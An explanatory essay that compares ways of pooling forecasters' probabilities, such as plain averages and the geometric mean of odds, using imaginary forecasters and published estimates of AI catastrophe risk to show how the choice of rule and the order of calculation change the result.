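Even if every forecaster conditioned perfectly, combining their probabilities into one would still require a formula, called a pooling rule. The choice of rule can change the answer a hundredfold. A commenter under *'Dissolving' AI Risk* illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps to catastrophe a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each step 99%. Aida's overall probability of catastrophe is therefore one in a million, and Bjorn's is 94%.

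### Four answers from the same two people

The plain average, or linear pooling, adds up people's probabilities and divides by the number of people, though it can also give some people more weight than others. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 99% to odds of 99. The geometric mean of two people's odds is the square root of their product. Dividing that number by one plus itself converts it to a probability.

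Either rule can go to work on the two totals, or on each step before the steps are multiplied.

| Method | Calculation | Total | Who might be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the totals | (0.0001% + 94.1%) / 2 | 47% | Either Aida or Bjorn, about everything |
| Plain average of each step | 54.5% to the power 6 | 2.6% | Either of them at each step, separately |
| Geometric mean of the totals' odds | √(0.000001 × 16.1) = 0.004 | 0.4% | Neither; the truth about the total lies between them |
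| Geometric mean of each step's odds | √(1/9 × 99) = 3.32, or 76.8%, to the power 6 | 20.6% | Neither; the truth about each step lies between them |

Someone who thinks that either Aida or Bjorn is right about everything can reach a risk estimate of 0.4% only by giving Bjorn a weight of about 0.4%. If she gives them equal weight, her estimate must be 47%.

The geometric mean of odds leans towards whoever is closer to 0% or 100%. Applied to each step before multiplying, it leans towards Bjorn, whose odds are 99 to 1 in favour, while Aida's are only 9 to 1 against. Applied to the totals, it leans towards Aida, whose odds are a million to one against, while Bjorn's are 16 to 1 in favour. Aida's total is extreme only because she multiplied six fairly mild doubts. With twelve such steps, the geometric mean of the totals' odds would give about three in a million, while the plain average of the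 totals would still be 44%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* favors 0.4% as the summary because the plain average treats Aida's one in a million almost as if it were 1%. Raising her total to 1% would indeed move the average by only half a percentage point. But that is appropriate for someone who gives the two views even odds. Aida's number matters only if she is right, and in that case the risk is small whether it is one in a million or 1%.

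Real forecasters usually differ less than this. On the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, Carlsmith's total is 4.6% and Soares's is 77%. The plain average is 41% when averaging the totals and 28% when averaging step by step. The geometric mean is 28% for the totals and 40% step by step.

### When everyone agrees that the steps are independent

Suppose that Aida and Bjorn both consider the six steps independent, so neither would change their estimate of one step after learning that another had happened. The plain average of their totals does not preserve this independence. It gives each step a probability of 54.5% and all six together a probability of 47%, which is possible only if the steps are strongly dependent.

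In 1977 Robert Laddaga raised this as an objection to the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who had proposed that groups settle on a weighted average of their members' probabilities. Laddaga thought people usually know from theory which events are independent. He argued that if all the members agree that two events are independent, the group should agree too.

The loss also occurs with moderate probabilities. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) give an example in which two people agree that two events are independent. One gives both events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. Their averages are 65% and 55%, which multiply to 35.75%, but the average of their probabilities that both events happen is 36.5%. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew trace back to this debate a theorem that covers every case with two people. A weighted average keeps two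 events independent only if the people agree on the probability of at least one of the events, or if one person gets all the weight. In every other case, the covariance between the two steps is not zero.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied to Laddaga with a proof that the alternatives are poor. They assumed that the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome, and that the group gives zero to anything that all its members give zero. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only weighted averages satisfy both assumptions, and the only ones that preserve every shared judgment of independence are those that copy a single member.

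That proof doesn't apply to the geometric mean, because it rescales its results to add up to 100%, so the probability of one outcome depends on the others. In Pennock and Wellman's example, it gives the two events probabilities of 66.7% and 55.1%, and gives both together 36.7%, which is exactly the product. The steps also stay independent for Aida and Bjorn if we list all 64 combinations of steps that happen or fail, pool each combination geometrically and rescale. The total is then 20.6%.

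But the geometric mean doesn't always keep events independent. Suppose everyone agrees that the speed of AI progress and the quality of government are independent, and that both affect whether a disaster happens. Taking the geometric mean of their opinions about all three will generally make the first two dependent. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more possible outcomes, no rule in a broad class that includes the geometric mean preserves every shared judgment of independence unless it copies one person. Pennock and Wellman later required a rule only to preserve independence between the events that people had set out to model, and to accept any opinion that everyone shares completely. They found that no rule in the class can do even this without copying one person.

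Another problem with geometric pooling is that the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, which is why it gave both 0.4% and 20.6%. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan both give a 50% chance of no rain. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. The pooled chance of no rain is 50% if we only distinguish "rain" from "no rain", but 51.5% if we also separate heavy rain from light rain before pooling.

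The difference is much larger for Aida and Bjorn. Their pooled risk of catastrophe is 0.4% when there are only two possibilities, catastrophe or no catastrophe. It is 0.7% with seven possibilities, one for each of the six steps where the chain might first break and one for the chain never breaking. It is 20.6% with all 64 combinations of outcomes for the six steps.

### A defect, or a trace of not knowing who is right?

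Lehrer and Wagner didn't think that losing independence mattered much. If four horses have chances of winning of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9, the chance that the first or second wins is 2/3, and the chance that the second or third wins is 1/3. Both statements are true only if the second horse wins, which has a chance of 2/9, the product of the two. So the statements are independent, but only by numerical accident, and no bettor would mind if the group's probabilities made them slightly dependent.

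This reply is weak for AI risk, where people argue about whether the steps are connected and have reasons for their answers. Lehrer and Wagner themselves accepted that independence sometimes matters, as in repeated trials, and that averaging can produce "puzzling anomalies" in those cases.

Repeated trials also suggest a better reply. The gambler with two biased coins knew that each coin's tosses were independent, but the tosses were still dependent for her because she didn't know which coin she had. In the same way, a reader can accept that the steps are independent if Aida is right and independent if Bjorn is right, and still learn something about the second step from the first.

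The dependence belongs in her estimate only if she would trust Bjorn more after the first step happened. Aida gave that step a 10% chance and Bjorn gave it 99%. If Bjorn's picture of AI might be right as a whole, his weight should rise from 50% to 91% when the step happens. As Elkin and Pettigrew report, Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that a plain average stays consistent with Bayes' rule only if the weights change in this way.

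The geometric mean doesn't reweight worldviews as evidence comes in. If the first of the 64-combination steps happens, the pooled probability for the second stays at 76.8%, and Bjorn gains no weight for his forecast. Supporters of the geometric mean consider a closely related property its main theoretical advantage: a group gets the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as the weights stay the same. That suits a committee that has to fix its procedure in advance, but it is a drawback for a reader trying to find out which worldview is right, because no worldview gains credibility by predicting well.

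Elkin and Pettigrew take the loss of independence more seriously than the need to change weights. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group can lose money for certain if its pooling rule discards a shared judgment of independence. For two of Aida and Bjorn's steps, the average of their totals is 49.5%, and the product of their average step probabilities is 29.7%. A group that averaged the totals but still treated the steps as independent would use both figures, so it would sell a $1 bet on both steps happening for 29.7 cents and buy it back for 49.5 cents. A group that used only the 49.5% would be safe, because an average of consistent probabilities is itself consistent.

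Averaging each step separately can also give different answers depending on the order of the steps. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, one person gives step A 20%, and gives step B 40% if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. The other gives A 80%, and gives B 80% if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. Averaging their probabilities for A, and then for B given A, puts the chance of both steps at 50% × 60% = 30%. Starting with B and then averaging A given B gives 63% and 52.9%, which multiply to 33.3%. Averaging their probabilities for both steps together gives 36% in either order. Pennock and Wellman proved that every rule that pools each conditional probability separately can give different answers for different orders, unless it copies one person or overrules a group that agrees completely. This matters less if the steps have a natural order, as Carlsmith's mostly do, but it shows that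 the step-by-step figure depends on more than what people believe.

### Whole views and hedged views

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining people's all-things-considered views. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the plain average. For example, a forecaster might estimate when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from methods like today's, and again if it comes from copying human brains in software. Only one of those assumptions can be right, so she should average the two results, weighted by how likely each assumption is. Sevilla also says the plain average suits hedgehogs, who know one big thing, while the geometric mean suits foxes, who know many small ones. He offered this as his best guess and said he was still confused about the question.

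The evidence for his default is its track record. In a tournament where about 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the plain average. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its mean squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the plain average. These were single questions with known answers, and the forecasters could mostly read the same news, so the results may not carry over to a long chain of steps towards an event that has never happened.

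One explanation for why it works comes from a simulation by a commenter under the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, in which experts watch the same process unfold but stop at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities, so a rule that favours extreme answers does better. But Aida's total is extreme because she multiplied six moderate doubts, and nothing suggests that she knows more than Bjorn.

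The post argues for the plain average. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.4%. A commenter suggested rescaling them to add up to 100%. The post's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two, the same problem Rodrigo and Stefan had with the rain.

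The plain average can still fail, according to the post. Suppose two experts both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and both end at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours the claim being false by 3 to 1. Combined, the evidence favours it being false by 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, are less favourable to the plain average than the post is. They think it may be justified as a procedure for reaching a group decision, but not as a way to get closer to the truth. For that purpose they prefer the geometric mean or a related rule that multiplies people's probabilities, depending on the information behind the opinions. This is a serious objection to averaging a panel's opinions, but it has less force against averaging over hypotheses, because if exactly one of several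 worldviews is right, the plain average follows from the laws of probability.

No formula that uses only the numbers can tell these cases apart. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player holding it would have given 0%, so the third player is certain to win. Yet every ordinary average of 50% and 50% is 50%. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* similarly criticizes an early impossibility theorem by Norman Dalkey, who had argued that no consistent way of combining people's probabilities exists. The theorem assumes that the group's probability depends only on the members' estimates, whatever the event is, an assumption the article calls unreasonable.

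Nora, Paul, Aida and Bjorn each answer every question from a single worldview. Carlsmith comes closer to weighing several. His 5% estimate already allows for the chance that Yudkowsky is right, so averaging it with Soares's total treats it as if it came from a single worldview. It would be better to ask Carlsmith and Soares each how high the risk is if his own worldview is right, and how likely he thinks it is to be right.

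### The two-coin objection

Another commenter under *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argued against geometric averaging with an example of two coins. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A player wins if both coins land heads, so her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

Over 1,000 such games, she would have the bad coin about 500 times and win 5 of those games, and have the good coin about 500 times and win 245. That makes 250 wins, or 25%, the plain average of 1% and 49%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, she gains $5 per game on average. Someone who believed the 9% would expect to lose about $11 per game, and so turn down a good bet.

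The commenter was objecting to the essay's headline figure of 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of its synthetic forecasters' totals, and thought the plain mean of about 9.6% was the right number to bet on. Sevilla's advice gives the same answer for the coins, since the second coin can't be both good and bad. So the objection rules out the geometric mean for anyone who believes that one of several worldviews is right but doesn't know which, though it doesn't refute Sevilla's default.

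### Keeping each worldview whole

For rival worldviews, then, the safest procedure is to keep each worldview whole, multiply the steps inside it, and average last. This doesn't force anyone to assume that Aida or Bjorn is right about everything. A reader who suspects that each of them might be right about some steps can add that possibility as another row:

| Worldview | Weight | All six steps | Contribution to the total |
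|---|---|---|---|
| Aida is right about everything | 40% | 0.0001% | 0.00004% |
| Bjorn is right about everything | 40% | 94.1% | 37.7% |
| Either may be right at each step, separately | 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **38.2%** |

The weights should reflect how likely each row is to be true, not how many people believe it. Suppose two friends who learned everything they know about AI from Bjorn join the discussion and repeat his numbers. A plain average over the four people would rise from 47% to 71%, although nobody brought new evidence.

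She can get the same result with Carlsmith's remedy by making "Bjorn's picture is right" the first premise, giving it a probability of 40%, and then adding the risk from the other two rows. This version makes it harder to overlook the premise that most of the total depends on.

Averaging last also helps with quantities other than probabilities. In reply to Sevilla, one commenter imagined two experts who put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. The institution will last 10 years on average if the first expert is right, and 1,000 years if the second is. Someone who gives them even odds should expect 505 years. Averaging the annual chances first gives 5.05%, which implies only about 20 years, so even the plain average goes badly wrong when it is taken too early in the calculation. The geometric mean of odds implies about 96 years.

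Anyone publishing an estimate could report both the average of products and the product of averages, along with their ratio. In the table above, the average probability of each step is still 54.5%, so the product of averages is 2.6% and the ratio is about 15. A ratio near 1 would mean that averaging before or after multiplying makes little difference, whereas one this large means that the total depends mainly on the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight from Aida to Bjorn adds almost one point to the risk, so arguing about that weight is more useful than refining the probability of any single step.

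### Doing without a single probability

Some of the trouble might come from asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of the visible sides that have one. But only one side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four might have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and the 4/6 its *Plausibility*, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

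Each expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (Belief), certainty that it won't, and ignorance. This can show disagreements that a single probability hides. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project initially estimated the risk at 25% and 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics see strong evidence against it and the worried group sees almost no evidence either way. Their disagreement would then be about the evidence for safety. Lohn doubts that the groups meant this, and nobody has asked them the questions needed to find out.

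The brief combines experts' views about one overall claim and doesn't discuss chains of steps. We can test whether its method avoids the problem by applying its rules to Aida and Bjorn, assuming neither admits any ignorance. Lohn describes two rules for experts with independent evidence. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

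| Rule | Applied to the totals | Applied to each step, then multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility both 0.002% | Belief and Plausibility both 59% |
| Yager's rule | Belief near 0%, Plausibility 94% | Belief near 0%, Plausibility 95% |

Dempster's rule is even more sensitive to the order of the calculation than the geometric mean. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends a form of geometric pooling. When those experts admit no ignorance, this method can give the same answers as ordinary geometric pooling, in which case the results would again be 0.4% and 20.6%.

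Yager's rule does avoid the problem. It gives nearly the same result either way because that result reflects little more than the distance between Aida and Bjorn. A range from almost 0% to about 95% accurately describes their disagreement, and a policymaker may learn more from it than from a falsely precise 2.6%. Lohn acknowledges that the various rules can give strange and conflicting results, and says that the aim is to describe and communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately. But the range isn't enough to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. To weigh the risk against other uses of the money, a policymaker still has to judge how likely it is that Bjorn is right.
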